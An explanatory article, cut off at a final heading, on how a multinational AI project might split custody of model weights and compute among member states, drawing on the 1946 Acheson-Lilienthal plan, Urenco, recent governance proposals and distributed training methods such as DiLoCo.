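# Split custody of a joint AI project: spreading compute and model weights across member states

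## What a single host could seize, and what splitting custody means

Under split custody, several states own an artificial intelligence (AI) model together and none can use it alone. The idea is part of proposals for joint projects, in which governments would pool money, chips and researchers to build a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as any other of its day. A member state is a government that owns part of such a project and has a say in it. A host is a member state with a project site on its territory.

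A data centre sits inside one country, whose police can enter it, whose grid powers it, and whose officials decide which foreigners may work there. The cables that link it to the other members also run through that country's territory. A treaty can forbid the host to seize the site, but if the host does so anyway, the treaty mostly gives the other members grounds for complaint. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, proposes a project of the United States and eight allies. The plan includes safeguards in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has created AGI (artificial general intelligence), which here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

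### Training a model and running it

A language model consists of an architecture, which fixes the order of the calculations, and weights, the numbers used in them. To train a model, developers start with random weights. They then repeatedly feed in text cut into tokens (four tokens make about three English words), compare the model's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens in batches that grew to about 134 million tokens. That implies more than 126,000 rounds of adjustment.

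During training, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. A checkpoint used to resume training must also contain the optimizer's data, the running averages that determine how far each weight moves in the next round.

Running a model leaves the weights unchanged. Chips pass a user's text through the layers of the model and produce the answer one token at a time. To run the model, the owner needs enough chips to hold the weights in memory, whereas training requires enough chips to process trillions of tokens within months. By the usual rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of running the model on it, so training on 17 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as producing about 50 trillion. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, took thousands of chip-years and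 cost $78 million, while running a model for a thousand tokens costs less than half a cent.

Openly published models show how few chips it takes to run a large model. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, and vLLM's guide to running it, *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives 16 chips as the smallest workable cluster at one byte per weight. Owners can also compress the weights by storing each number less precisely. With stronger compression, NVIDIA runs the later Kimi K2.6 on eight of its H200 chips or four of the newer B200s, while AMD spreads the roughly 2.78 trillion weights of Kimi-K3 over eight chips. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a model of about 750 billion weights, 338 gibibytes on disk, running on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory. The laptop can keep only a small part of the model in memory and has to read the rest from disk, which is far slower, so this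 set-up would be too slow to serve a government. Serving many people at once takes more chips. The set-up for Kimi K2 in LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) has 128.

A host that seized even a small part of a training site would therefore have enough chips to run the model. The number of chips it seized would determine how many copies it could run at once and whether it could train a successor.

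### Four powers that "control" runs together

A state's control of a model may mean that it holds the weights, can run them, can stop others from running them, or has a vote on what the project does. In practice, a state can have some of these without the others.

The most common case is holding a model's weights without being able to run it. Anyone may download the weights of Kimi K2.5, another trillion-weight model, but Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a computing centre's guide, is written for a specialised server. A person without such a server can do little with the weights. The gap between holding and running is small for a state, since a state can find sixteen chips. Encryption widens the gap, because a state with an encrypted copy and no key can't read the weights.

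An episode from June 2026 shows the difference between two more of the powers. Customers of the American company Anthropic used its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the company's servers and never had the weights. In a private letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department required US permission before any foreign national, anywhere, could have access (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, traces the order to Amazon's report of a way round Fable's safeguards. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

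So the customers could run the models without holding them, and the government could stop everyone without the weights or a seat on the company's board. The order worked because the models ran on the servers of a company that obeyed it. A foreign state with its own copy and its own chips could have ignored the order. The clause on employees is perhaps the most relevant to a joint project, because it shows that a host could shut the other members' staff out of their own model without sending anyone to the site.

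Voting power is separate from custody. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders would share 15%, an average of under 2% each. Major decisions, including any release of the weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A small founder would therefore have a formal say in these decisions, possibly with no chips on its soil, but the voting rule would not prevent a host from copying the weights. Forethought seems to accept this, since the plan adds encryption and kill switches, which would let a member disable project compute even on another member's territory.

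Split custody is meant to keep any one member from running the model alone. A design can prevent each member from holding all the weights, or it can let a member hold them in a form it cannot run without the others. Either way, the members also gain some power to stop each other. If all five members of a project must take part before the model runs, any one of them can halt it by refusing, and so can a fire at one member's site. This is a reason to require only some of the members, such as three of five.

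### What there is to take

Suppose a project has five members, A to E, and five sites of equal size, one in each country. Its model has one trillion weights at 2 bytes each, so the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A line carrying 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 27 minutes, and it would fit on a single portable drive. Sixteen H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the whole model uncompressed. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, because it also stores the optimizer's data. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two more numbers for every weight, usually at 4 bytes each. Such a checkpoint is at least 10 terabytes and takes over two hours to copy on the same line.

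Now A sends its police into the site on its territory and seizes the chips there. Because chips can't be copied, the other four countries lose the use of whatever A takes, and the loss is obvious. For the same reason, the seizure doesn't give A access to the chips in those countries.

The weights are different, because A can copy them and leave the original in place. As host, A controls the building's switches, cables and disks, so the other members could not limit how fast it copies. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes copying as trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. RAND treats the size of the files as a help to the defender, who can more easily notice or block a large transfer, but this mostly helps against outsiders, such as a foreign hacker whom a company can slow down by limiting the traffic leaving its servers. The other members also could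 not recall a copy later, because they would never know how many A had made.

The weights are also the asset A could use soonest. RAND names only two other things a thief would need: chips to run the model, and the architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say in a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that a frontier model's weight file confers "immediate, deployable capability".

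A can also copy the code and training methods. These are harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across software, documents, messages and researchers' memories, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation. The methods help their owner build the next model, given chips, data and engineers, but they don't provide a working one. A joint project probably could not split this asset at all, because the members' researchers learn the methods by doing the work. But a seizure would not take the methods away from members whose researchers had already learned them.

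A stolen model also becomes outdated as methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace held, members left without a copy could in principle rebuild the lost model two years later with about an eighth of the original compute. They would need their own chips, and two years may be a very long time to be without a model that another state has.

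Finally, A can detain the staff, but it cannot duplicate them or count on willing work. It may try threats. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes extortion against employees or their families. On the first night, A would probably need only someone who knows the passwords, someone who holds a key, and someone who can restart a stalled system. A's own nationals on the staff may be able to meet all of these needs.

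### The events a design has to survive

A design that holds up against one kind of trouble may do badly against another, so each needs a check against the following events.

- Seizure by one host. A host takes physical control of the site on its territory against the other members' will. Most security research has a different attacker in view. RAND lists armed break-in and military takeover among its 38 ways to steal weights, but its analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign country stealing in secret, and it warns that organisations will have a significantly harder time where intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. A quiet copy made by the host's technicians belongs here too, except that the other members then get no alarm.
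- Collusion by several members. Two or more members pool what they hold and act without the rest. An arrangement that stops A alone can still fail against A, B and C together.
- Theft by an outsider. A state or group outside the project gets the weights by hacking, bribery or force. Spreading the project can make this more likely, since five full copies give a thief five places to try, and RAND counts additional, less secure copies among the ways in. Insiders are the other weak point. AI Frontiers describes how the US National Security Agency, after Edward Snowden's leaks, began to require two authorised people to sign off on high-risk tasks, which is the logic of split custody applied to individuals.
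- A member leaving. A member withdraws, under the treaty's rules or in breach of them, and takes its site and its people with it. The remaining members need to know whether they can still run and train the model, and what the leaver can do with whatever it keeps.

Seizure is the most concrete test of split custody. If A cut the cables between its site and the others tonight and detained the foreign staff, what would A hold tomorrow morning, and what would B, C, D and E hold?

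If the project's only site were in A and A seized it, A would hold all the chips, every checkpoint, the code and any people it detained, and the model could keep running throughout. The other four members would keep their votes, whatever their researchers at home remembered, and any documents or copies that had already left the country. With five sites and a full copy of the weights at each, A would hold a fifth of the chips and a complete working model. The others would keep four-fifths of the chips and the same model but would have no say over what A did with its copy.

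## Proposals for spreading a joint project over several states

The argument for spreading dangerous facilities over several countries is older than AI. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, March 1946) set it out for the US government. The report is better known as the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee that asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the panel of five consultants that wrote it.

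### The 1946 argument

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium, and it alone would run the plants that make bomb material. States could keep most research and the safer kinds of power reactor. The consultants rejected the simpler idea of leaving the plants to national governments and sending in inspectors. By one estimate, a single uranium-separation plant would have needed 300 inspectors. Even they would have had to guess at the operators' intentions, because developing nuclear power and developing a bomb involve largely the same work.

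An international owner still has to put its plants somewhere, and the consultants assumed that a host might one day take them. Their case for spreading the plants rests on these premises:

- No guard can hold a plant against its host. A United Nations force at the gate would be a token.
- The real protection lies in the plants elsewhere. If the other powers have similar plants and stockpiles at home, a state that seizes the ones on its own soil need not gain a lead.
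- Nobody can mistake a seizure for something else. Only the Authority may run such plants, so a state that runs one has broken the rules whatever reason it gives.
- Seizure does not yield weapons at once. The consultants thought a seizer would need a year or more to make enough of them to influence a war.
- The other states can use that time. They might act together or alone, and the United States in particular could take over the plants on its own soil and prepare for atomic war.

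So after one seizure, every other host might well seize its own plants. The consultants seem to have accepted this. One of their criteria for a good plan was that if it failed, a nation such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with any other. Spreading the plants was meant to make the Authority's collapse survivable, and would have done little to prevent it.

The year's delay also depended on how the Authority managed its material and where it put its plants. It would keep its stockpiles small and "denature" bomb material by mixing in substances that made it unsuitable for weapons but left it usable as reactor fuel. It would choose which countries hosted its production plants based on strategic balance, even if other countries needed the power more, though each host could choose the site within its borders.

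Denaturing drew doubts within weeks. According to a Department of State press release on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened a group of the project's leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, said the public seemed to overestimate denaturing. Twenty-five years later, nobody had demonstrated it in practice. Without it, a seized stockpile is much closer to a bomb, and the warning time falls below a year.

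The Soviet objections were broader. Andrei Gromyko rejected the American proposals in July 1946, both as a whole and in their separate parts. Soviet diplomats argued that international ownership violated national sovereignty, and that an authority with such powers could paralyse a country's economic development. They also wanted the bomb banned. According to *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), the Soviet Union abstained in the vote of 31 December 1946 because there was no ban. The United States would not give up its bombs until adequate controls existed.

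The order of these steps mattered because the United States would have kept its advantage for years. It had all the large plants, and Barnard and colleagues assured Washington that it would be in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed at any point during the transition. Soviet officials had good reason to read this as a warning. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and that November the General Assembly suspended the talks. A joint AI project would have the same difficulty if one member started with most of the chips.

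The 1946 argument applies better to AI chips than to model weights. In the project with five members, A to E, the chips are much like the plants of 1946. If A seizes its site, the other four keep theirs, everyone can see what has happened, and A needs months to train a new model. The weights are more like a stockpile of finished bombs, since A can use them the same night. If every site has a full copy, B, C, D and E can also use the model that night, so nobody has fallen behind and the 1946 test is met. But each of the five can now run the model alone, which split custody is supposed to prevent.

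### Urenco, a version that was built

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany later built something close to the 1946 balance on a small scale. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, they agreed to enrich uranium together. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce the low share that is enough for power stations or the high share that bombs need. The joint company, Urenco, has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany.

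Each plant can enrich uranium without the other two. If the Dutch government seized Almelo, it would hold working centrifuges, and Britain and Germany would still have theirs. The arrangement therefore offers balance, and international inspectors who check what the plants produce provide early warning. However, no host depends on its partners to run the machines it already has.

Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have never seized the Urenco plants they host, but this is weak evidence that dividing the plants among them restrained them. The three states are allies, Britain had nuclear weapons long before Urenco existed, and the other two have renounced them. The partners found it harder to control their centrifuge designs than their plants. Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs from a Dutch partner firm to Pakistan in the 1970s.

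### Forethought's plan for an AI project

The fullest plan for AI is Forethought's note of January 2026. It proposes nine founding countries. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with each other, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later as an ordinary member. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s, in which the United States also had the largest share.

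The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Members would promise not to train any model outside the project using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations without the project's permission. Other countries that kept to the same limit would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models, and countries that broke it would lose all trade in AI.

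Half of the project's compute would stand in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The weights would be encrypted, "if technically feasible", with a part held by each founder, and unlocking them would take the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine. (Shares of the key would thus follow a different count from votes.)

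The stated purpose of both safeguards is to guard against defection by the United States. The author treats theft by non-members as a separate problem and answers it with very strong information security. The plan still puts the largest site in the United States, the member the author trusts least, for practical reasons. The United States is unlikely to join on other terms, its electricity is generally cheaper, and it could expand its power supply more easily than many of the other members.

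The appendix contains a draft treaty in plain English that includes the half-and-half division of compute. The draft also binds the United States on paper, since major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the AI should not be loyal to any single country. But it has no clause on kill switches or on encrypting or dividing the weights. Negotiators who started from this text would have voting rules to restrain the United States but no physical means of stopping it from using the model alone.

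Encryption protects stored weights from a host that lacks the key, but the weights must be decrypted before chips can run the model. Once six founders have agreed to unlock the model for use, a readable copy exists in some data centre, quite possibly an American one. Encryption then protects only the stored copies, unless the chips themselves prevent their operator from reading the running copy.

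The note is work in progress from a line of research that the author does not plan to continue, and the author considers its specifics almost certainly wrong. The author also worries that such an unusual institution would be slow and bureaucratic, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies do. Involving more governments means more people and places to protect, which could make the project easier to steal from than a purely American one. But government involvement might improve on private companies' current security, and a developer with no rivals would have more time to secure its weights.

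The note lists ways to persuade the United States to accept such terms. They include inducements, such as shared costs, foreign talent and first claim on new chips, and threats, such as cutting off the machines needed to make chips. The author concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. The author adds that the threats need not be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what happens.

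However, if each founder could use its kill switch alone, New Zealand could halt the whole project, which would be a large concession to ask of a state with 52% of the votes.

### What a share of the chips is worth

A short calculation shows what a host could do with its part of the compute. Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and generating T tokens with it takes about 2 × N × T.

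Suppose the project trains its model in 100 days on all its chips. A host that seizes a share s of them needs 100/s days to train an equal model from scratch. In 100 days, the seized chips can do s × 6 × N × D operations. Generating a token takes 2 × N operations, so they can generate 3 × s × D tokens in that time. The last column below sets D to 17 trillion, the number of tokens Arcee's Trinity Large was trained on.

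| Share of the chips | Days to train an equal model | Tokens generated in 100 days, as a multiple of D | The same, for D = 17 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 3 | 51 trillion |
| 50% (the United States under Forethought's plan) | 200 | 1.5 | 25.5 trillion |
| 20% (one of five equal sites) | 500 | 0.6 | 10.2 trillion |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 5.1 trillion |
| 6.25% (the average for Forethought's other eight founders) | 1,600 | 0.19 | 3.2 trillion |

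Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, but the table assumes equal efficiency. Even if the host with a tenth of the chips managed only a third of the training efficiency, it would still get 17 billion tokens a day, or nearly 13 billion English words. Shared among 100,000 officials, that is more than 120,000 words each.

A host with a smaller share of the chips has proportionally less capacity both to train a new model and to run the existing one. If training takes 100 days on all the chips, a host with a tenth of them needs 1,000 days, and after the first 100 its partly trained model is probably of little use. It can run the existing model from the first night. Spreading the chips therefore delays the host's next model by years but only limits how much it can use the existing one.

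By the standard of 1946, a seizure should leave the other members at least a year to respond. If a training run takes 100 days on all the project's chips, no host could then have more than about 27% of them. Forethought's plan gives the United States half, so it could complete the run alone in 200 days. The other eight founders together would also need 200 days, but only if they could train across all their sites as if they were a single site. The average founder working alone would need more than four years.

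Some of these delays could be shorter. If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a host with a tenth of the chips could wait a year, train for another year with the better methods, and finish after about 720 days instead of 1,000. A host may also have chips outside the project, and a government that had just seized a joint project might be willing to commandeer private data centres too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, against 79,000 for the rest of the G7.

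Other delays could be longer. If the next model needs ten times the compute of the last one, a host with a tenth of the chips would take 10,000 days, or 27 years, to train it. The host would have to obtain more chips or find much better methods.

Forethought worries about a seizure after the project has created AGI. By then the current model can do research on its own successor, so a defector would get most of what it wants by running that model. Dividing the chips protects the other members least at this stage, and they would depend most on a lock on the weights.

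### Plans that leave the weights unassigned

Two other proposals spread compute over several states without making the United States government the dominant partner. Neither has a rule to stop a member from using the model alone.

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* in November 2025. The paper, by Abecassis and 28 coauthors including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, addresses "bridge powers", countries with real strength in AI but too little to stay at the frontier alone. It proposes a "semi-distributed structure" with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Abecassis and colleagues think researchers need to work together in large groups, and that concentrated compute will keep a marginal advantage over compute scattered across sites.

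Much of the hardware would come from public projects under way. Germany has the Jupiter supercomputer with 24,000 chips, France expects another large machine in 2026, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If the project consisted of five such sites of equal size, each in a different country, each host would have the 20% shown in the table.

The blueprint proposes that the project avoid, as far as possible, compute located in non-member states or owned by foreign companies, because a foreign provider could read the data, tamper with the model or cut off access. It accepts that better hardware security might one day make foreign sites safer. A member that hosts a core facility could do all of these things to its partners, but the blueprint contains no provision for this.

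Abecassis and colleagues also do not say who would store the weights. They leave the founders to choose between licensing the model to members, running it from a central body, releasing it openly, or some mixture, and they assume licensing for illustration. A licence that comes with the weights gives every licensee a full copy. A central body leaves the working copy with whichever state hosts it, and an open release ends custody altogether. Abecassis and colleagues also expect individual facilities to run the model for users. Unless a technical barrier prevents it, each facility would then have a copy that its host could take.

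Project Tapestry is further along because its partners have already trained models together. The AI Alliance (2026), a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science advisor. The alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline* describes an "N + 1" design, in which dozens of national nodes train on data that cannot legally leave their countries and then merge their updates into one shared model.

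According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, each partner keeps its own data and compute. Partners send their weights to a core, which combines them and sends back an improved base model. Each partner may build its own version and own it outright. The design is thus meant to give every partner a copy. A partner that left would keep its chips, its data and the latest model it had received.

The first results, from 1 September 2026, suggest that a broken connection would do little to interrupt such a partner. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only weights. When one site dropped off, the others carried on training from the last update they had. This is useful if cables break by accident, but it also means that a host could cut the cables itself and continue training.

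These were small trials. The partners plan a small base model of their own by the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort from summer 2027 at the earliest, if they find the compute and the money. According to the technical site of AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, the project could also start from a model whose weights are already public, in which case there would be no secret weights to guard at first. The project's main page names no country for the core and describes no measure to stop a host from seizing it. This is less of an omission than it would be in Forethought's plan, because AI Alliance wants participants to keep control of their own data, models and deployment, and has not promised that they will restrain each other.

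### Two arguments for keeping the chips together

Some proposals would not spread a joint project over several states. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI and let investors from around the world buy shares. Foreign governments and citizens would get a financial stake and some influence by owning shares, within rules set by the host government. Corporate law, property rights and any international commitments the host makes would protect these investors.

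This has practical advantages. Companies, shares and courts already exist, the engineers can put their chips wherever training works best, and there are fewer sites to defend against thieves. Expropriating foreign shareholders would also deter future investors. But all the chips and weights could stand in one country, so a host that expropriated the shareholders would be in the first row of the table. The US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models shows how quickly a government can override a company's arrangements with foreigners, and foreign shareholders would have had no physical means of resisting it. The fear of losing investors may restrain a government in normal times, but it would probably matter less to one that believed it had just acquired AGI.

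The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, objects to the project itself because it considers superintelligence too dangerous for anyone to build with present methods. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's draft. States would have to move any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would monitor its use. Gathering the chips in a few places makes them easier to count and monitor.

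American officials once considered a similar solution to the nuclear problem. A later paper in the State Department's files traced the risk of seizure mainly to plants operating on a state's territory or within its easy reach, and noted that stopping production would remove it. MIRI's draft would not fully remove the risk, because the chips would remain and a host that expelled the inspectors could use them to train a large model. Expelling them would be as clear a warning as seizing a reactor would have been in 1946. The host would need months of training to produce a new model, but it could immediately run any model it already had, on more chips than a divided project would have left within its reach.

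## Training across sites when every site holds the whole model

The simplest way to train one model in several countries is to put a complete copy in each. Engineers call this data parallelism because the sites divide the training data but not the model. Companies already train this way across their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 were each trained in several data centres, though the distances between them are not public. It calls training "distributed" when a central body coordinates the sites and "decentralised" when no one does. A joint project would be distributed, but each site would answer to a different government.

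### One round, step by step

Take the five-member project and its trillion-weight model again. All five sites start with the same random weights. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The project draws a batch of text, say 134 million tokens, and gives each site a different fifth of it.
2. Each site runs its fifth through its own copy of the model and works out a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the change that would reduce the error on that text.
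3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Each site applies the average to its own copy.

The copies start the round identical and receive the same change, so they end it identical. The result is the same as if one large site had trained on the whole batch.

No single chip at a site holds the whole model. Engineers split it across many chips using several methods at once. *Agora* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers combined four methods on 16,384 chips. But the site as a whole holds a complete copy, and the host controls the site.

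The exchange in step 3 is the main thing that slows training across distant sites. The gradient has one number per weight, so it is as large as the weight file, 2 terabytes. The sites usually pass it round a ring, so each line carries roughly the size of the model in every round. On a line of 10 gigabits per second, that takes up to 27 minutes. Over 126,000 rounds, the exchanges alone would take five or six years. A project that wants to finish in 100 days has about 69 seconds per round, so it must either build much faster lines or exchange less often.

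### Building bigger lines

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates what the bigger lines would cost in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* It considers whether a company could train a model on 10 gigawatts of power without finding it all in one place. Its scenario has 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity, connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. They train a model of 72 trillion weights for 100 days, with a round every 4.8 seconds.

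Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, which lengthens the run by at most 5% even if the chips sit idle during it. Light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so most of the quarter-second is spent transmitting the data. This requires a bandwidth of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches. That is a very small part of the total bill, since the data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks of chips another $150 billion.

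*GeoPipe* (2025) disagrees, calling dedicated high-capacity networks between data centres impractical because they are expensive and use bandwidth inefficiently. Epoch AI's numbers partly support the second objection, since its lines would carry data less than 5% of the time. But a buyer spending $240 billion on the rest can probably afford lines that are mostly idle. Suppliers seem to expect such buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing routers and optical equipment to link clusters in different regions, though it warns that distance still causes delay.

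Epoch AI's estimate assumes dedicated fibre buried in one country. Epoch AI already lists permits for building across US state lines among the difficulties. A joint project would need permission from every country on the route, and probably undersea cables as well. Epoch AI gives the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, as 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth of what the network in its estimate needs. If the sites had one such cable to themselves, each exchange would take nearly 6 seconds, and the 100-day run would last about 220 days.

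Linking sites across the sea is much easier for a smaller model. With a trillion weights and 69 seconds per round, an exchange can take 3.4 seconds and add only 5% to the round. This requires a little under 5 terabits per second, about a fortieth of MAREA's capacity. Even a ring of fibre around the Earth would add only a fifth of a second of delay.

A host can still interrupt such a run. In ordinary data parallelism every site has to finish every round, so if A stops, B, C, D and E also stop until they restart without it. Losing A turns the ring connecting the sites into a chain. If C also leaves, B can no longer reach D and E, so a joint project would want some spare lines.

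### Exchanging less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, took the other course. In their method, whose name is short for Distributed Low-Communication, each site trains alone for hundreds of rounds before it exchanges anything. Let W be the shared weights after the last exchange, and Wₘ the weights at site m after H rounds of training on its own data. With M sites, the average change is

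Δ = (1/M) × Σ (W − Wₘ)

where the sum runs over all the sites. The new shared weights are

W′ = OuterOpt(W, Δ)

OuterOpt is the rule for applying the change, and "outer" distinguishes it from the ordinary training inside each site. The simplest rule is W′ = W − Δ, which averages the sites' weights. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and the five sites move it to 1.10, 1.04, 1.06, 0.98 and 1.02. Then Δ is −0.04 and the new shared value is 1.04. Douillard and colleagues got better results from Nesterov momentum, a rule that also carries over some of the movement from earlier exchanges. Every site then receives W′ in full and resumes training from it.

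They tested the method with eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 rounds. Their model of 150 million weights predicted text slightly better than one trained on the same amount of data with an exchange in every round, and it needed 500 times less communication. Lengthening the gap between exchanges from 50 to 1,000 rounds raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by only 2.9%. But their largest model had 400 million weights, 1/2,500 as many as the five-member project's.

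If the method works at that size, the project no longer needs a special cable. With H at 500 and 69 seconds per round, the sites exchange data every nine and a half hours. Each exchange takes 27 minutes over the 10-gigabit line, which adds less than 5% to the training time.

This saving may reduce the model's quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging them is not the same as training one model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to using 1.5 times less training compute. It also notes that the largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. This gap is weak evidence against a joint project, because Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible and mainly doubts that small developers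 can gather enough chips, a problem that governments with large data centres would not have.

### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by a Google team in April 2026, describes a version without the wait. Each group of chips, which the team calls a learner, trains its own copy of the model and never pauses for the others. A central synchronizer merges the copies one piece at a time.

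The team divided the model into 24 fragments and scheduled one for merging each round, so each fragment's turn comes every 24 rounds. The synchronizer waits until at least K learners have reported (K was 1 in most of the experiments), and a little longer if there is time to spare. It then fetches the fragment from the learners that reported, merges their versions, and sends the result to all the learners to replace their own. A learner that is broken or late misses that merger.

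The update is the one above, applied to a single fragment, except that learners no longer count equally:

Δ = Σ cₘ (W − Wₘ) / Σ cₘ

Here cₘ is the number of tokens that learner m has processed since the fragment's last update, multiplied by its average number of tokens per round, so a learner that has done more work has more influence. The team found that the learners' changes mostly point in unrelated directions, so a plain average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. For most of the model, they therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately.

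The main benefit is that a broken chip delays only its own learner. The team measured this as goodput, the percentage of the cluster's time spent on useful training. They simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year, so in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds. "Elastic" data parallelism can drop the failed chips and continue with the rest, but the whole cluster pauses while it reconfigures.

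| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Elastic data parallelism | Four learners | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 96% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 93% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 89% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 82% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 73% | 80% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares the 88% for eight learners with the 27% for data parallelism without elasticity. The elastic version, at 58%, is the fairer comparison. The advantage is also smaller in smaller clusters. Five sites of 100,000 chips each, the size of the European Union's planned gigafactories, would fall between the table's second and third rows. The team chose the failure rate and chip counts arbitrarily, so the table shows how the methods compare but can't predict how a real cluster would perform.

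The team trained real models on roughly a thousand chips and imposed the simulated failures on them. Under the failure pattern of 1.2 million chips, a model of 5 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests with the team's method and 69.7 with elastic data parallelism. On image tests, the scores were 58.6 and 59.4, respectively. Without simulated failures, the two methods also scored similarly at 9 billion weights, the largest size compared. These results are more encouraging than Epoch AI's figure of 1.5, but a frontier model may be a hundred times larger or more, and nobody has published a test at that size.

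The team also trained a model of 12 billion weights with eight learners in four regions of the United States, on connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre. Data parallelism over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The trial therefore shows that the method works over ordinary connections, but not how much a joint project would save. All the sites belonged to one company in one country.

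The paper's bandwidth figures come from a simulation. For a model of 5 billion weights, eight data centres and one second of computing per round, data parallelism needs 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, or 0.84 if the sites send each number in 4 bits instead of 16. With five seconds of computing per round, data parallelism needs 40 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.68, or 0.17 with 4-bit numbers. In a real run with 2 billion weights, sending 4 bits instead of 16 raised the error by 0.09%, while sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

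The five-member project's model has a trillion weights, 200 times as many as the model in the simulation, but its rounds are also 69 times as long as the simulation's one-second rounds. If the required bandwidth scales in proportion, the project would need about 10 gigabits per second, or less than 3 with the 4-bit numbers.

### What every host gets

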